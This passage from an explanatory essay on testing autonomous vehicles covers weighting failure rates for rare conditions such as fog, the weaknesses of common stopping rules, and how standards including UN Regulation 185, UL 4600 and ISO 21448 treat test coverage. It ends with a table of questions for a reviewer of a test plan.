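where *wᵢ* is the share of trips in condition *i* and *rᵢ* is the failure rate in that condition.

Suppose the search in stage 2 finds several failures in thick fog, which the vehicle will meet on 1 trip in 1,000. The search's own success rate would overstate *rᵢ*, so the testers use 500 runs from the reserve to test the vehicle in thick fog, choosing the other conditions at random with the frequencies they expect in fog. The vehicle fails in 100 of them, or 20%. Fog therefore adds 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002 failures per trip, or 2 in 10,000 trips.

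The 3,000 typical runs in stage 5 may still all pass, because only about three of them take place in fog. A vehicle with no other fault has a 55% chance of completing all 3,000 without a failure. If they all pass, the upper bound on the overall failure rate is about 10 in 10,000. Combined with the roughly 2 in 10,000 attributed to fog, this suggests an overall rate between about 2 and 10 in 10,000. The testers should not add the 2 to the 10, because the typical runs were a sample of all conditions, including fog.

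The frequency of fog is often the least certain number in the calculation. With 500 runs, the 95% interval for the failure rate in fog is about 17% to 24%, and variation within that range hardly changes the result. But if the vehicle meets fog on 1 trip in 200 instead of 1 in 1,000, fog's contribution rises fivefold.

Counting all 3,500 runs as if they were typical would give a failure rate of 2.9% (100 failures), more than 140 times the estimated contribution of fog. Another 10,000 easy runs without a failure would lower the rate to 0.7% without making the vehicle any safer, because the pooled rate depends mainly on the share of hard tests the testers chose to run.

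Published scores can differ for the same reason. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) compares the systems' results on the CARLA Leaderboard with their results in situations designed to be critical. It reports significant discrepancies and attributes them to differences in how the two methods generate test cases and assess risk. An average of the two scores would not show how a system performs under either method.

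### When to stop

Testers can set a stopping rule for each stage before it begins. Every common rule has a weakness.

One rule for discriminating tests is to stop when no rival model has a probability above 5%. With equal starting probabilities, the runs at 30 m and 60 m left the distance and deceleration models at 4.8% each. The testers would have stopped after these runs and accepted the time model, although the vehicle began to brake at 55 m. The probabilities covered only the three listed models. If the list had also included the catch-all model, at 20%, the testers would have continued under this rule.

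Testers searching for failures may stop after, say, 500 runs without a new type of failure. If they had planned exactly those 500 runs, they could claim with 95% confidence that a new type appears in fewer than 0.6% of runs chosen in the same way. The claim is weaker if they kept searching until they had 500 such runs in a row. It also doesn't cover conditions that the search program never tries, and a program that keeps producing one kind of crash can easily go 500 runs without finding a new type. The stopping point also depends on how testers define a type. If they count every collision as the same type, the search will soon seem complete.

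A third rule is to stop testing when the information expected from the next run is worth less than the run costs. Applying it requires an estimate of what acting on a wrong model would cost. Suppose that cost is $50,000 and there is a 10% chance that the leading model is wrong, so the expected loss is $5,000. A $2,000 live run that is expected to reduce the chance to 2% would cut the expected loss to $1,000. That saves $4,000, so the run is worth making. After that, another $2,000 run would not be worth making, because it could save at most $1,000.

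The 10% again depends on which models the testers listed, and it is hard to put a price on a death. The rule also applies to one run at a time, so testers who follow it can miss two runs that are informative only together, such as those at 8.3 and 20 m/s in the T-optimal design.

Testing under typical conditions can mislead if testers restart the count after each failure. A vehicle that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has a 5% chance of completing a planned trial of 3,000 runs without a failure. If testers keep restarting without repairing anything, its chance of producing 3,000 consecutive clean runs within 10,000 is 37%.

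### What current rules and guides ask for

The 2025 Department of Defense guidebook explicitly covers every kind of test in the plan except discriminating tests. Its methods include operational and mission-based, adversarial, failure path and boundary testing. The guidebook is advice for military programmes and describes itself as "not a directive", so a programme can omit any of these methods.

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but cannot handle a situation. It separates known hazardous scenarios, which developers can test deliberately, from unknown ones, which they have to look for. According to guidance from the University of York, simulation can show that a system copes with known triggering conditions but provides weaker evidence about unknown ones, so some tests of the actual vehicle, on a track and on open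 roads, are always necessary.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, centres on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. The developer has to justify the mix of tests, as the standard does not prescribe a fixed set.

The United Nations regulation on automated driving is the newest of these documents. In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that officials expect the rules to enter into force in January 2027.

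The forum adopted the same rules under two agreements. Countries under the 1958 agreement accept one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted under the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country in the second group must start its own adoption process and can decline after giving written notice.

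The version under the 1958 agreement is UN Regulation 185. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes its main provisions on testing. Manufacturers must cover nominal situations (normal driving), critical ones (where the vehicle must act promptly to avoid or reduce a crash) and failures such as a broken sensor. They must also state their metrics and targets and explain how their scenarios give "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries". The ODD, or operational design domain, is the set of conditions the system is designed for. Assessors then judge the simulated, track and road tests together.

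Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, concludes that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation. The provisions it quotes do not support so strong a conclusion, because real-world testing is one of the three sources of evidence.

The "boundaries" in the regulation are the edges of the operational design domain, such as the highest permitted speed or the heaviest permitted rain. The braking vehicle's behaviour could jump at 55 m, in the middle of that domain, and a manufacturer could test every edge without finding the jump. The same is true of the European Union's existing *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets separate performance requirements for nominal scenarios, critical scenarios, failures and the boundaries of the domain.

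The UN rules leave much to the assessor. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that a co-chair of the group that drafted them said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed guidance encouraging manufacturers to justify which scenarios they chose and how many. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the revised text no longer refers to statistical methods for setting sample sizes. A manufacturer could therefore justify running 3,000 tests without calculating what failure rate those tests rule out.

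None of these provisions calls for writing down a decision model and trying to refute it. The Department of Defense comes closest by recommending that testers measure the system's internal decision process. *Trustworthy Autonomy* calls for such a test, but it carries a notice that its views are not the department's official position.

An assessor under the UN rules might still be able to request one. Another Commission proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let assessors consider the claims in a manufacturer's safety case when they choose scenarios for confirmatory tests. If a manufacturer claimed that its car kept away from road edges, an assessor could ask for a run beside a ditch.

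### Questions for a reviewer

A finished plan can satisfy all of these documents and still contain tests that reveal little. Li and colleagues describe two kinds. In a false rejection, the test is impossible to pass, such as when another car cuts in closer than any brakes could handle. In a false acceptance, the test is too easy. For example, a car that reaches a green light at a speed and distance that let it drive straight through will pass whether it drives properly or recklessly.

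Li and colleagues also found that most of the eight autopilots they examined were inconsistent within a manoeuvre. An autopilot could complete a manoeuvre from one starting position but fail when started partway through it. A reviewer should therefore ask what each test could have shown, as well as whether the system passed.

| Question | Fault it would reveal |
|---|---|
| What result would make you reject the decision model, and did you write it down before the run? | No result could contradict the model, or the testers widened the tolerance afterwards |
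| Which rival models fit the results so far, and where do their predictions differ? | Most runs took place where every model predicts the same behaviour |
| Could the system pass this test without the ability you are testing? | False acceptance |
| Could any system with these brakes and sensors pass it? | False rejection |
| Which conclusions assume that passing one test implies passing an easier or later-starting one? | Untested gaps between the test points |
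| Where did the operational profile come from, and what happens to the failure rate if rare conditions are five times as common? | The rate depends on a guess |
| Which runs went into the failure rate, and how did you weight them? | Someone averaged hard tests as if they were typical |
| Did live runs check simulated passes as well as simulated failures? | The simulator hides failures |
| Which software version did each run use? | Some of the evidence describes an older system |
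| Has anyone chosen tests that the developers have not seen? | Developers tuned the system to a known set of scenarios |
| When did you choose the stopping rule? | The testers stopped at a lucky moment |
| How many runs remain for investigating surprises? | The testers will have to explain an unexpected result without testing the explanation |
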